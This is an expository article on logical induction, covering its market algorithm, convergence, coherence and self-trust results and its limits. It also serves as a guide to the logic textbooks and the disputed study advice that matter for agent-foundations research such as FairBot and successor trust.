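This function adds a price to a number of shares, which makes no economic sense, but it has a useful fixed point. Since T is continuous, so is f, and therefore f(p) = p for some p. There are three possibilities:

- T(p) = 0, so the trader does nothing.
- p = 1 and the trader buys. It pays $1 for shares worth at most $1.
- p = 0 and the trader sells. It gets nothing for shares worth at least nothing.

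In each case, the trade makes no profit in any world. When a strategy covers several sentences, the prices form a point in a cube with one dimension for each sentence, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point.

The number of shares a trader buys or sells must vary continuously with the price. If a trader bought one share whenever the price was below 50 cents and sold one otherwise, it would trade at every price, and the trade might make money. A trader that buys ½ − p shares at a price of p dollars also buys below 50 cents and sells above, but it makes no trade at exactly 50 cents.

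The coordinates of a fixed point may be irrational, so the market uses an approximation. On day n, it goes through all lists of rational prices for the sentences in question until it finds one at which the trade gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. A machine can test each list because only the truth values of finitely many sentences matter. The search must end because rational prices close enough to the fixed point pass the test. Over all days, the trader gains at most ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1 dollar.

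### The algorithm

The method so far protects the market against one trader with a known strategy. To protect it against all efficient traders, Garrabrant and colleagues combine them into a single trader.

1. **List the traders.** No algorithm can tell whether a program always finishes in polynomial time. The market therefore lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial, and runs each program only for as long as its polynomial allows. If the program has not produced a valid strategy by then, it trades nothing that day. Every efficiently computable trader appears somewhere on this list.
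2. **Cap their losses.** For each trader and each whole number b, the market makes a version with a budget of b dollars. It scales down the trader's order whenever the full order could push the net value below −b in some plausible world. If the original trader's net value has already reached −b in a plausible world, this version stops trading.
3. **Combine them.** The market multiplies the orders of trader k with budget b by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ and adds them all up. Trader k joins on day k. There are infinitely many budgets, but beyond a certain size a budget no longer restricts anything, so the sum reduces to a finite one.
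4. **Set the prices.** The market finds approximate fixed-point prices for the combined trader. It then moves on to the next day.

Suppose some trader on the list exploited these prices. Because the trader's losses are limited, its version with some budget b would exploit them too. The combined trader would receive a fixed fraction of that version's unlimited gains, while all the other versions together could lose at most $2, the sum of b × 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ over all k and b. The combined trader would therefore also exploit the market, which contradicts step 4, where its total gains stay below $1. So no efficient trader exploits the market.

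The listed theorems affect prices only through the budgets in step 2, apart from anything the traders compute themselves. While φ is open, the budget of a trader that has bought φ must cover its losses in worlds where φ is false, and the budget of one that has sold φ must cover its losses in worlds where φ is true. When the process lists φ, the buyer can bet with its winnings, and the seller loses its stake permanently. Traders that tend to be right therefore gain influence over later prices.

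The restriction to fast traders is necessary. Svozil (2026), in *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading*, proves that for every computable trader there is a computable sequence of prices on which each of its positions loses money. The sequence is tailored to that trader, and another trader can profit from it. If a program generates prices that change every day, a trader that can run the program ahead of time makes money every day. The market of Garrabrant and colleagues is also a program, so it cannot withstand all computable traders. It withstands all fast traders at once, partly because it only has to prevent unlimited gains and does not have to make any trader lose money.

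### Prices in the limit

The price of each sentence converges. If the price of φ were below 40 cents on infinitely many days and above 60 cents on infinitely many others, a trader could buy one share each time it was low and sell it each time it was high. It would gain at least 20 cents per round and never own more than one share. The real proof uses a continuous version of this rule. A trader that instead bought 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000 would also profit on every round, but its possible losses would have no limit, so it would not count as exploiting the market.

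The limiting prices P∞(φ) form a coherent probability assignment, because a trader could profit from any lasting violation of coherence. For example, suppose PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true, but the price of φ ∨ ψ stays 5 cents below the sum of the prices of φ and ψ. A trader can then buy φ ∨ ψ and sell φ and ψ every day. Once the relevant theorems are on the list, the shares cancel out in every plausible world, and the trader keeps 5 cents from each day's trade.

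P∞ gives probability 0 or 1 only to sentences that PA decides. Suppose the price of an undecided sentence fell towards 0. A trader could buy one share at 50 cents or less, another at 25 cents or less, and so on, halving the limit each time. It would spend at most $1, but its possible gains would grow without bound, because it would keep adding shares and on every day some plausible world would make the sentence true. Since PA doesn't decide "PA is consistent", P∞ gives that sentence a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The Gaifman condition therefore fails, as it must for any limit-computable coherent assignment over PA.

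P∞ itself is not computable. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, find that this obstacle is more general, since several natural requirements for probabilities over a language with arithmetic lead to assignments that no formula of arithmetic defines. Weakening those requirements in the most natural way makes the probabilities definable but still not computable.

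### Patterns before proofs

Like the inductively coherent algorithm, a logical inductor can give theorems high probability long before the deductive process proves them. If φ₁, φ₂, … is a quickly computable sequence of theorems (a machine can write down the nth one in time polynomial in n), then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1 as n grows.

Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA cannot prove this in general, and running it on input n takes an enormous time. Let φₙ be the sentence "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2". PA proves each φₙ, since a proof can trace the program's run on input n. If Pₙ(φₙ) were below 0.99 on infinitely many days, a trader could buy one share on such a day, wait until the deductive process settles the sentence, and then buy another on a later such day. Each purchase would earn at least a cent, and the trader would never hold more than one unsettled share. The trader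 may have to wait a very long time between purchases, but the definition of exploitation has no time limit.

The inductor also learns how sentences are related. Even if it cannot predict the program's output on input n, its prices on day n for "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" add up to nearly 1 when n is large. Otherwise, a trader would profit by buying or selling all three together, whichever was true. This property of the prices is one of the conditions for inductive coherence, all of which logical inductors satisfy.

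Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received unproved formulas from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After verifying enough of them, Hardy had reason to trust the next one before finding a proof.

The same theorem applies to consistency. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. If PA is consistent, "no proof of a contradiction in PA has at most f(n) symbols" is a theorem for each n, so the probability the inductor assigns it on day n approaches 1. The same holds for ZFC, even if the inductor receives only theorems of PA. An algorithm that assumed every theory was consistent until it found a contradiction would do equally well here. But if a program quickly generates a sequence of inconsistent theories, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to "the nth theory is inconsistent" also approaches 1, even if the shortest contradictions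 are very long.

### Digits of π

The Ackermann function grows extremely fast. Let A(n) be its value when both its inputs are n. A(4) already has far too many digits to write down. Let φₙ be the sentence "the A(n)th decimal digit of π is a 7". Nobody knows a quick way to predict these digits. Suppose they are unpredictable in the sense that no rule a trader could compute, even using market prices, picks out infinitely many of these sentences among which the long-run proportion of true ones differs from 10%. Then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 0.1.

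If the price kept falling below 9 cents, for instance, a trader could buy each time. About a tenth of the shares it bought would pay $1, so it would gain at least a cent per share on average. Once the deductive process has settled an individual sentence, the price of that sentence eventually gets close to 0 or 1.

Similar results hold for calibration. If infinitely many of the sentences have prices near 80 cents, and the proportion of true ones among them converges, it converges to about 80%. The result can fail without convergence. Suppose unpredictable sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and all the sentences in a block have the same truth value. A price of 50 cents is right for each sentence, but by the end of a block nearly all the sentences so far share that block's truth value, so the proportion of true ones never settles near 50%. For such sequences, the guarantee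 is only that the average price comes arbitrarily close to the proportion of true sentences infinitely often.

### Prices of sentences about prices

The market is a program, so sentences of arithmetic can describe its prices, and a logical inductor's prices for those sentences become accurate. For example, if φₙ is a quickly computable sequence of sentences and the price of φₙ on day n is clearly above 70 cents, then the price that day of the sentence "Pₙ(φₙ) > 0.7" approaches $1.

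The diagonal lemma gives a sentence χₙ for each n with

PA ⊢ χₙ ↔ Pₙ(⌜χₙ⌝) < ½.

The sentence χₙ is true exactly when its price on day n is below 50 cents. If that price were often below 49 cents, traders could profit by buying χₙ, because it would be true. If it were often above 51 cents, they could profit by selling. The price Pₙ(χₙ) therefore approaches ½.

In the previous section, Christiano's probability assignment P also gave such a sentence probability ½, but that sentence was about the final probabilities, and its truth value depended on an infinitesimal. Here χₙ is about a rational number that the market computes on day n. If that number is 0.4999, χₙ is true, PA proves it, and its price later rises towards $1. The traders cannot exploit the difference between the price on day n and the later price, because their strategies are continuous and they have to write them down before they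 know which side of ½ the price will fall on.

A logical inductor also has a form of trust in its later prices. Its expected value on day n for a quantity X between 0 and 1 is the average of its prices for "X > 0", "X > 1/n", "X > 2/n" and so on up to "X > (n − 1)/n". Let φₙ again be a quickly computable sequence, and take a later day, such as 2ⁿ. As n grows, the price of φₙ on day n approaches the expected value, on day n, of the price of φₙ on day 2ⁿ. So an inductor does not keep pricing these sentences at 30 cents while its expected value for their later prices is 60 cents.

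A stronger theorem concerns conditional probabilities. Roughly, for large n,

Pₙ(φₙ | the later price of φₙ is above p) is at least about p.

For example, even if an inductor's current price for a conjecture is low, its price conditional on later pricing the conjecture above 95% is at least about 95%. The exact theorem replaces the condition "above p" with one that takes effect gradually as the later price rises past p. Without this change, the theorem would be false. If φₙ is equivalent to "the later price of φₙ is below ½", then φₙ must be false if its later price is ½ or more.

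Logical inductors only partly avoid the limits that Löb's theorem imposes, since their trust is approximate and develops over time. But unlike the agents with proof-based successors, they do not need a stronger theory to justify trust in a weaker one.

### What logic the proofs use

The algorithm needs very little logic. It requires an enumeration of PA's theorems and uses truth tables to test which worlds are plausible. It treats a sentence that begins with a quantifier as a unit with no internal structure, so the principle that "∀x A(x)" implies "A(3)" affects market prices only through the listed theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the units could just as well be the bits of a webcam image.

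| Result | Logic | Other mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm works | Enumerability of theorems, truth tables | Brouwer's theorem, time-limited computation |
| Prices converge | None | Limits |
| The limit is coherent | Every proof uses finitely many theorems; compactness | Measure theory |
| Undecided sentences keep intermediate probabilities | A sentence PA does not refute is true in some plausible world each day | Geometric series |
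| Patterns of theorems, digits of π | Truth tables | Time-limited computation, long-run averages |
| Accurate prices for sentences about prices, trust in later prices | Representability | Continuous approximation |
| The price of χₙ approaches ½ | Representability, diagonal lemma | Limits |

Interpreting P∞ as a measure on complete theories uses compactness. The proofs underlying the table do not use Löb's theorem, provability logic, or any set theory beyond everyday notation.

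Model theory matters mainly for understanding the results. The limiting price of "PA is consistent" stays below $1 because the listed theorems never rule out worlds with a nonstandard "proof" of a contradiction. Nonstandard numbers also complicate the definition of expected values, since a quantity that PA can define may have a nonstandard value in some world. In that case, the definition replaces the value with the least upper bound of the ordinary rational numbers that do not exceed it.

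### Limits

All the guarantees concern what happens eventually. One could set every price to 0 on day 23 and still have a logical inductor, since no finite number of bad days makes a market exploitable. Nor can one calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could compute, for every sentence φ and every ε > 0, a day after which the price of φ is always above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. To decide whether φ is a theorem, we could then run two searches side by side:

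- one for a proof of φ
- one for an ε and a day after the computed one on which the price of φ is 1 − ε or less.

If φ is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If φ is not a theorem, its limiting price is below $1, so only the second search succeeds. Running both searches would therefore decide whether any given sentence is a theorem of PA, which no program can do.

The running time is enormous because the algorithm combines ever more traders and searches for prices by brute force. Some slowness is unavoidable, since a logical inductor over PA has to be slower than the traders that must be unable to exploit it. If a program could compute Pₙ(χₙ) in time polynomial in n, a trader could run it before placing an order, then buy χₙ if the price is below 50 cents and sell it otherwise. The trader would gain at least 50 cents on every bet, and by waiting for each bet to settle before making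 the next, it would exploit the market.

Garrabrant and colleagues accept both objections and call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They compare it with Solomonoff induction. That method is not even computable, but its central idea of weighting many predictors by accuracy and simplicity is common in practical machine learning. They suggest trying the market method on a limited domain with very fast traders and approximate prices, and say that whether this would work is an empirical question. In a shorter 2017 account, Garrabrant and colleagues add that how the algorithm updates its probabilities is not very transparent, so there may be a more principled theory of how a single step of reasoning should change probabilities.

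A logical inductor also does not choose actions, or even decide which sentences to think about. It can supply the confidence before a proof that Levine asks for, by assigning a probability to "the opponent cooperates". But an agent choosing between 5 and 10 dollars also needs to know what would happen if it took the action it will not take. Garrabrant and colleagues see some reason for hope in the example of Fermat's last theorem. In 1993, before Andrew Wiles had proved it, mathematicians could say sensibly what would follow if it were false, for example that certain unusual elliptic curves would exist. Until the deductive process settles such a question, worlds with either answer remain plausible, so the inductor's conditional probabilities may well be sensible too. No theorem guarantees this, because the limiting probability of the false alternative is 0.

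## What the standard logic textbooks cover

Standard textbooks cover most of the logic used to study proof-based agents and trust in successors, and two free guides help newcomers choose among them. Nate Soares wrote the MIRI research guide in 2015 for people who want to work on these problems. It has been updated only lightly since, and it gives chapter numbers for some of the books it lists. Smith's guide, corrected and reprinted in January 2024, is for people teaching themselves mathematical logic. It recommends books on each topic and describes their level.

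### Sets: Halmos

Paul Halmos's *Naive Set Theory* (1960) has 25 short chapters. "Naive" means that Halmos introduces the axioms of set theory informally and doesn't build a formal theory on them. Chapters 1 to 10 cover sets, ordered pairs, relations and functions, and chapter 23 covers countable sets and Cantor's theorem. Almost every paper on agents assumes the notation in these chapters. Chapters 17 to 21 introduce the ordinals, which researchers use to label sequences of theories in work on successor trust. The book doesn't cover inaccessible cardinals.

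In a 2013 *Book Review* of Halmos, Soares advised reading the whole book but swapping the last two chapters, because Halmos presents the arithmetic of cardinal numbers before defining them.

The book is hard going for someone new to proofs. David, in *Book Review*, had a background in software development and about two months of university mathematics. David spent at least as much time on other sources as on the book, put it aside twice to finish easier ones, and postponed the exercises until after an introduction to proofs. Some of the vocabulary is dated. Halmos's "axiom of substitution" is now called the axiom of replacement.

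Smith recommends the first five chapters of Tim Button's free *Set Theory: An Open Introduction* to readers who need only the basics. For the ordinals, Smith's main suggestions are Derek Goldrei's *Classic Set Theory*, written for independent study, and Herbert Enderton's *The Elements of Set Theory*.

### First-order logic: Enderton

Enderton also wrote *A Mathematical Introduction to Logic*, the first-order logic textbook on MIRI's list. Chapter 1 covers propositional logic. Chapter 2 defines first-order languages, structures and proofs, and proves the completeness and compactness theorems. Chapter 3 covers arithmetic and incompleteness. It starts with weak theories with only some of the usual operations. It proves Gödel's first incompleteness theorem for arithmetic with exponentiation, and then shows that addition and multiplication are enough.

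Sections 2.1 to 2.6 matter most for the research on agents. Compactness implies that PA has nonstandard models, makes measures on complete theories countably additive, and helps show that a probability predicate exists.

Enderton assumes no prior knowledge of logic, but expects readers to be comfortable with abstract mathematics. Smith reports that students often find the book challenging as a first text, and suggests starting with *Mathematical Logic* by Ian Chiswell and Wilfrid Hodges. Christopher Leary and Lars Kristiansen's free *A Friendly Introduction to Mathematical Logic* is also approachable and includes extensive answers to its exercises.

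An earlier version of MIRI's list instead recommended the first two chapters of *Model Theory* by C. C. Chang and H. Jerome Keisler. Soares later judged that book useful but much harder than this work requires, and Enderton enough by itself. The research on successor trust uses only material from about the first two chapters of *Model Theory*, and an introductory logic textbook teaches that material more gently. For example, Soares notes in a *Book Review* of *Computability and Logic* that Chang and Keisler prove compactness in about a paragraph, while *Computability and Logic* gives the proof a whole chapter.

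The results themselves support this judgement, since they rely on completeness, compactness and the existence of nonstandard models, which all come at the beginning of model theory. Chang and Keisler wrote for people who want to go much further. Zaldivar (2012), in *Model Theory*, calls their 650-page book the first successful textbook to organise the subject's basic results systematically, and the University of Colorado's *Math 6000 Spring 2026* (2026) still lists it for a model theory course.

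Readers who want more model theory than Enderton provides have three gentler options. Chapter 6 of Goldrei's *Propositional and Predicate Calculus* works slowly through applications of compactness. Jonathan Kirby's *An Invitation to Model Theory* has only 176 pages of main text and, according to Logic Matters' *Kirby*, does not presuppose a first logic course. María Manzano's *Model Theory* suits readers who already know first-order logic, according to Logic Matters' *Manzano Model Theory*.

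### Computability and incompleteness: Boolos, Burgess and Jeffrey

*Computability and Logic*, by George Boolos, John Burgess and Richard Jeffrey, begins with computation and then uses it to study logic, an order that suits research on agents that are programs. Chapters 1 to 8 cover countable sets, diagonal arguments, Turing machines and the halting problem, and prove that several definitions of computability are equivalent. Chapters 9 to 14 cover first-order logic. Chapters 15 to 17 encode formulas as numbers, show that arithmetic represents every computable function, and derive the diagonal lemma and Gödel's first theorem. Chapter 18 proves Löb's theorem and the second incompleteness theorem.

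Soares assigns chapters 1 to 18, so the reading ends with Löb's theorem. These chapter numbers apply to the fourth and fifth editions. In the third edition, which Boolos and Jeffrey wrote without Burgess, the chapters on incompleteness and the unprovability of consistency are 15 and 16. A University of Oxford reading list uses the third edition's numbering, and Smith prefers that edition for its elegance.

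Soares's *Book Review* praises the book for showing how results work where other authors only state them. For example, the book shows how to write a set of sentences that describes a particular Turing machine, and another sentence that follows from them exactly when the machine halts.

Soares told a sixteen-year-old that school mathematics was enough preparation. Another reader replied that they had followed the first chapter but could not do its first exercise. To help with this kind of difficulty, volunteers at RAISE's *AI Safety Prerequisites Course* wrote online lessons that pair textbook readings with problems and full solutions.

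The review treats chapters 19 to 27 as optional. Chapter 25, on nonstandard models of arithmetic, is still worth reading because these models explain what an agent is reasoning about when it considers an action it will not take. Soares picked up the book for provability logic, which chapter 27 introduces, but found the chapter rushed.

Readers need to supplement the book on two topics in computability. Michael Sipser's *Introduction to the Theory of Computation* proves the recursion theorem at the start of chapter 6 and then introduces oracles. Robert Soare's *Turing Computability* covers limit-computable sets and the arithmetical hierarchy.

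### Gödel's theorems in more detail: Smith

Smith's *An Introduction to Gödel's Theorems* covers much of the same material in a different order. It proves informal versions of the first incompleteness theorem early, then the formal versions, and leaves Turing machines until the last part. The second edition is free online, and Smith expects readers without much mathematical background to be able to follow it. Readers who want only the main results can start with Smith's *Gödel Without (Too Many) Tears*, which is about 130 pages long.

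Chapters 24 to 27 cover the diagonal lemma, Rosser's theorem and Tarski's theorem. Chapters 31 to 36 cover Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the derivability conditions and Löb's theorem. They are useful for understanding what changes when a theory expresses provability in an unusual way.

Smith points out that neither this book nor *Computability and Logic* proves the second theorem in full. Both omit the long proof of D3. Readers can follow the proofs about FairBot without it, but they need it to understand the bounded versions.

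### Provability logic: Boolos

Chapter 2 of Boolos's *The Logic of Provability* (1993) fills that gap. The book also covers GL, the modal logic of provability, in enough depth for the work on cooperating programs. Readers need some familiarity with first-order logic and incompleteness but no modal logic.

Soares recommends chapters 1 to 5, and 6 to 9 for enthusiasts. The first five introduce GL and its translation into arithmetic, define its possible-worlds semantics, and prove that GL is complete for that semantics and decidable. But two of the chapters for enthusiasts are essential for understanding programs such as PrudentBot:

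- Chapter 7 analyses formulas without variables. The outcome of a match between modal agents is given by formulas of this kind.
- Chapter 8 proves the fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that each match has exactly one outcome.

Chapter 9 proves Solovay's theorem. Readers interested only in cooperation proofs can skip it, because those proofs use the easier converse, which is in chapter 3. The later chapters, including those on provability logic with quantifiers, have had no role in this research.

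Smith finds Boolos's earlier and shorter book, *The Unprovability of Consistency* (1979), a more attractive place to start, though it is harder to get. Craig Smoryński's *Self-Reference and Modal Logic* (1985) is another option.

### Books for particular problems

Four more advanced topics matter for only some of the research.

**Models of PA.** Richard Kaye's *Models of Peano Arithmetic* (1991) is a graduate text for readers who know basic model theory. Chapter 6 describes the order of a nonstandard model and proves "overspill", the result that a formula true of every standard number is also true of some nonstandard ones. Chapter 9 constructs formulas that define truth for sentences of limited complexity. Tarski's theorem does not rule these out, because none of them covers all sentences.

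**Fragments of arithmetic.** Petr Hájek and Pavel Pudlák's *Metamathematics of First-Order Arithmetic* (1993) is a research monograph about PA and weaker theories. Chapter I shows how much of logic such theories can formalise, and chapter III covers self-reference. Chapter V covers bounded arithmetic, in which induction applies only to formulas whose quantifiers have explicit limits. Of these books, Hájek and Pudlák's is the closest to the study of agents with limited computing power.

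**Progressions of theories.** Torkel Franzén's *Inexhaustibility* (2004) starts from the basics. The first two thirds cover logic, computability, incompleteness and some material on ordinals, and the final chapters cover Turing's and Feferman's progressions. Soares instead suggests Franzén's much shorter article, *Transfinite Progressions*, as background for research on successor trust.

**Large cardinals.** Kenneth Kunen's *Set Theory* (2011) and Thomas Jech's *Set Theory* (2003) are both graduate texts. The University of Oxford's *Reading List* assigns Kunen's first two chapters for its set theory course. Kunen's first two chapters, or chapter 12 of Jech, explain why an inaccessible cardinal gives a model of ZFC, the main fact behind Fallenstein and Kumar's reflection principle. Both books go on to cover forcing, which readers can skip. Chapter 5 of Peter Andrews's *An Introduction to Mathematical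 Logic and Type Theory* is a suitable introduction to higher-order logic.

The table matches each tool with chapters and uses. BBJ stands for Boolos, Burgess and Jeffrey in the fourth or fifth edition.

| Tool | Book and chapters | Where the research uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Sets, functions, countability | Halmos, 1–10 and 23 | Notation throughout |
| Completeness and compactness | Enderton, sections 2.1–2.6; or BBJ, 9–14 | Measures on models, the probability predicate |
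| Computability and the halting problem | BBJ, 1–8 | Agents as programs, limits on coherent probabilities |
| Representability and the diagonal lemma | BBJ, 15–17 | Sentences about their own proofs, probabilities or prices |
| Löb's theorem | BBJ, 18; or Smith's Gödel book, 31–36 | FairBot, the five-and-ten problem, successor trust |
| Provability logic | Boolos, 1–5, 7 and 8 | PrudentBot and other modal agents |
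| Nonstandard models | BBJ, 25; Kaye, 6 | The chicken rule, failures of the Gaifman condition |
| Ordinals and progressions | Halmos, 17–21; Franzén, final chapters | Sequences of successors that use weaker theories |
| Inaccessible cardinals | Kunen, I–II; or Jech, 12 | Reflection in higher-order logic |

### What the logic textbooks leave out

Standard logic courses do not teach probabilities on sentences, topological fixed-point theorems or bounded proof search. Each requires a different kind of source.

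**Probabilities on sentences.** No standard textbook covers this topic, so newcomers have to read papers. Soares suggests starting with *Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty*, an overview by Soares and Fallenstein, followed by papers by Gaifman, by Hutter and colleagues, by Demski and by Christiano. This list predates logical induction, so it also needs the 2016 paper by Garrabrant and colleagues.

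For probability theory, Soares recommends the first four chapters of E. T. Jaynes's *Probability Theory* and chapters 1, 5, 6 and 9 of William Feller's *An Introduction to Probability Theory and Its Applications*. He leaves out chapter 8 of Feller's first volume, which is unusually relevant because it proves the law of the iterated logarithm, which is used to define an "irreducible pattern" in the Benford test, and shows that no betting system can beat a fair sequence of coin tosses. Jaynes largely avoids measure theory, so readers who want Carathéodory's extension theorem need a book such as Patrick Billingsley's *Probability and Measure*.

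**Topological fixed points.** James Munkres's *Topology* covers compactness in chapters 3 and 5, including Tychonoff's theorem on infinite products, and proves Brouwer's theorem for the disc in chapter 9. It does not cover Kakutani's theorem, for which the best sources come from economics. Kim Border's *Fixed Point Theorems with Applications to Economics and Game Theory* covers the finite-dimensional version. The infinite-dimensional version, which is required for the probability predicate and reflective oracles, is in chapter 17 of *Infinite Dimensional Analysis* by Charalambos Aliprantis and Border. Soares's guide also links to Garrabrant's *Fixed Point Exercises*, a set of problems for readers who would rather work out the theorems themselves.

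**Bounded proof search.** Introductory books cover whether a proof exists, but rarely how long it is. Smith's Gödel book is a partial exception, since chapter 28 shows that a stronger theory can have enormously shorter proofs of the same theorems. The best next step is Pudlák's survey *The Lengths of Proofs*, in the *Handbook of Proof Theory* (1998). It covers how long a proof must be to show that a theory has no short contradiction, and several open questions about bounded agents depend on this. Critch's paper is still the source for the bounded version of Löb's theorem.

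### Proofs a learner can check by machine

Machine-checked proofs contain the steps that textbooks omit. A learner can open one in a theorem prover, go through it line by line and see what remains to be proved at each point.

Lawrence Paulson completed a proof of both incompleteness theorems in the prover Isabelle in 2013, including a full proof of the derivability conditions. Paulson used a theory of finite sets in place of PA, because pairs and sequences are easier to code as sets than as numbers. The details therefore differ from those in most textbooks, but the overall argument is the same. Russell O'Connor had earlier proved the first theorem for arithmetic in the prover Coq, now called Rocq.

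For provability logic, Marco Maggesi and Cosimo Perini Brogi proved in the prover HOL Light that GL is complete for its possible-worlds semantics. They also wrote a procedure that searches for a proof of a given formula and, if the formula is not a theorem, constructs a model in which it fails. A learner can use it to test examples such as this one from Smith:

□(p ↔ ¬□p) → □(p ↔ ¬□⊥).

This theorem of GL expresses the familiar fact that Gödel's sentence is equivalent to "PA is consistent".

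In Lean, the *Foundation* project covers first-order logic, both incompleteness theorems and provability logic, including Solovay's theorem. It is the most natural starting point for anyone who also wants to read the Lean proofs by Berns and by Duclaux and colleagues about cooperating programs. These libraries are easier to use after a textbook, because their authors organise them for the proof assistant and seldom explain why a proof proceeds as it does.

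## What to learn first: the advice and the evidence

Nobody needs every chapter of these books, and the people who work on the problems disagree about how much logic a newcomer needs. Their advice ranges from five university courses in logic to part of a day spent on Löb's theorem.

### The advice

*Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers* (2013), by Louie Helm of MIRI, has the longest and oldest list of logic courses. (MIRI used "Friendliness" to mean that an AI is safe and beneficial.) It recommends 22 subjects, from cognitive science to parallel computing, and five of them belong to mathematical logic: set theory, mathematical logic, incompleteness and undecidability, metamathematics, and model theory. Helm's reason for including logic is that a self-improving AI will have to get around Gödel's theorems somehow, so its designers should know them well.

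Helm gives less justification for the more advanced courses. Helm calls mathematical logic essential for the mathematics of self-modification, but says of metamathematics only that it would be surprising if it held no clues. For model theory, Helm offers just a joke in which a colleague glances at the eventual solution and compliments its model theory. One reader pointed out that the list had no game theory.

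Soares replaced this list with a much narrower one, limited to what a reader needs to follow MIRI's current papers. After the basics of sets, computability, logic and probability, the reader picks one research topic and studies it in depth. Provability logic comes under decision theory, and a separate textbook on first-order logic comes under successor trust, so someone who picks another topic can skip both. Soares lists topology, category theory and type theory among the optional subjects, and asks readers not to "grind away for the sake of grinding away".

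Garrabrant, who led the work on logical induction, gives two answers to what mathematics to study in *Fixed Point Exercises* (2018). The first is to take the introductory class in every subfield, because later classes have been much less helpful. The second is to learn enough mathematics to understand all fixed-point theorems. Garrabrant considers these answers very similar, since fixed-point theorems appear throughout mathematics and understanding them takes little more than a first course in each subject. MIRI added this advice to the top of Soares's guide in 2019.

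John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, also prefers breadth, but for a different reason. He argues that if a field's tools were enough to solve its open problems, somebody would probably have solved them already, so a newcomer should collect tools from many other fields. He also thinks most of the benefit of a subject comes from the first exposure or two. His list is very long but contains almost no logic beyond practice in writing proofs and *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's popular book on self-reference. When a reader suggested a serious course on Gödel's theorems, Wentworth replied that the concepts matter and that proving everything carefully is tedious. Another reader argued that studying one or two small topics in extreme depth can change how one sees everything else, which studying only the basics rarely does.

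Vanessa Kosoy's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* (2023) includes no textbook of mathematical logic. Kosoy models an agent as a learner and asks how closely and how quickly it approaches the best possible performance. The list therefore covers computational complexity, probability, information theory, functional analysis (the study of infinite-dimensional spaces) and the theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The paper on logical induction is among the bonus materials. Kosoy gives no argument against logic, and offers the list only to people who want to work on this agenda.

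Levine recommends the Iliad Intensive, a month-long, full-time course, to mathematicians. Its organisers ask for deep learning, linear algebra, calculus, probability, information theory and some theoretical computer science, but not for mathematical logic. The April 2026 materials have 19 modules, each designed for one day. A single day covers Löb's theorem, the Löbian obstacle, logical induction and updateless decision theory, along with arguments for utility maximisation and the thermodynamics of optimisation.

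### Where the advisers disagree

Much of the difference between the three lists comes from their intended readers. Soares wanted people to be able to read proofs about agents, Kosoy wants them to be able to prove that a learner does well, and the Intensive spends much of its time on neural networks. Each list could be right for its own purpose, but the advisers also disagree about which models of agents are likely to lead to progress and whether studying logic in depth is worth the effort.

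Soares's reliance on proofs was provisional from the start. An agent that assesses a more intelligent successor has to reason about it abstractly, and in 2015 Soares called formal logic the best available way to study such reasoning "in lieu of a working theory of logical uncertainty". Logical induction provided such a theory a year later. Since then, research on successor trust has turned mostly to agents that maximise expected utility, and much of the work on embedded agents now concerns Bayesian learners. Proof-based work has also continued, and Duclaux and colleagues expect that extending it to more realistic games will require increasingly automated proof search.

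Self-reference remains a problem when agents are learners. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* learn to predict universes that contain other agents like themselves. They therefore need a reflective oracle, and proving that one exists takes a fixed-point argument. A newcomer who has never seen a diagonal argument would have trouble seeing why its existence needs proof. The learning-based approach therefore still requires the recursion theorem and fixed points, though not provability logic.

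### What the results used

The research results are better evidence of how deeply to study logic than anyone's advice. In the table, "first course" means an introduction to logic or computability that reaches Löb's theorem, and "second course" means a specialised textbook.

| Result | Logic it uses | Depth of the logic | Other mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot cooperates with itself | Löb's theorem | First course | None |
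| Outcomes for PrudentBot and other modal agents | Provability logic, including its fixed-point theorem | Second course | None |
| Cooperation with bounded searches | Bounded Löb's theorem, lengths of proofs | Research papers | Rates of growth |
| Spurious proofs and the chicken rule | Löb's theorem, completeness, soundness | First course | None |
| Löbian obstacle | Löb's theorem | First course | None |
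| Endless sequences of theories that trust the next | Second incompleteness theorem, arithmetical hierarchy | Second course | A few facts about ordinals |
| Reflection in higher-order logic | Soundness theorem, models built from sets, inaccessible cardinals | Second course | Programming a theorem prover |
| Coherent probabilities as measures | Compactness, diagonal lemma | First course | Measure theory |
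| Probability predicate | Diagonal lemma, compactness | First course | Kakutani's theorem in infinite dimensions |
| Reflective oracles | Recursion theorem, limit-computability | First course | Kakutani's theorem in infinite dimensions |
| Logical induction | Enumerability of theorems, diagonal lemma | First course | Brouwer's theorem, time-limited computation |

Seven of the eleven results need only a first course in logic, and in four of those seven the harder mathematics lies outside logic. This fits Garrabrant's advice best. The second half of that advice also covers the diagonal lemma, the recursion theorem, the fixed-point theorem of provability logic, and the theorems of Brouwer and Kakutani, which together supply the self-referential step in most of the rows. It leaves out proof lengths and the arithmetical hierarchy.

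No row of the table needs more than the beginning of model theory, so a full course in it, as Helm suggests, is hard to justify as a first step. Soares treats topology as an optional extra, which looks wrong because Kakutani's theorem is the hardest part of the probability predicate, and the paper that introduced the predicate is on Soares's own reading list.

The table reflects a large selection effect. People trained in logic chose these problems and solved them with the tools they had. MIRI also recruited partly through its reading lists; Helm asked anyone who already knew most of the 22 subjects to get in touch. The table therefore shows what was enough to get the existing results, but not whether the same people would have got further with learning theory.

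It also records what a reader needs to follow a finished proof, and finding a proof may require more. When Fallenstein described an endless descending sequence of sound theories, other logicians had already proved that such sequences exist. A researcher familiar with that literature would have known from the start that the search could succeed. But McCallum brought advanced set theory to Garrabrant's problem about a space of agents, and the positive half of the result still fails Garrabrant's elementary test with the circle. Two cases prove little, but they suggest learning the basics well enough to test an argument, and studying in depth the one area where one hopes to prove something new.

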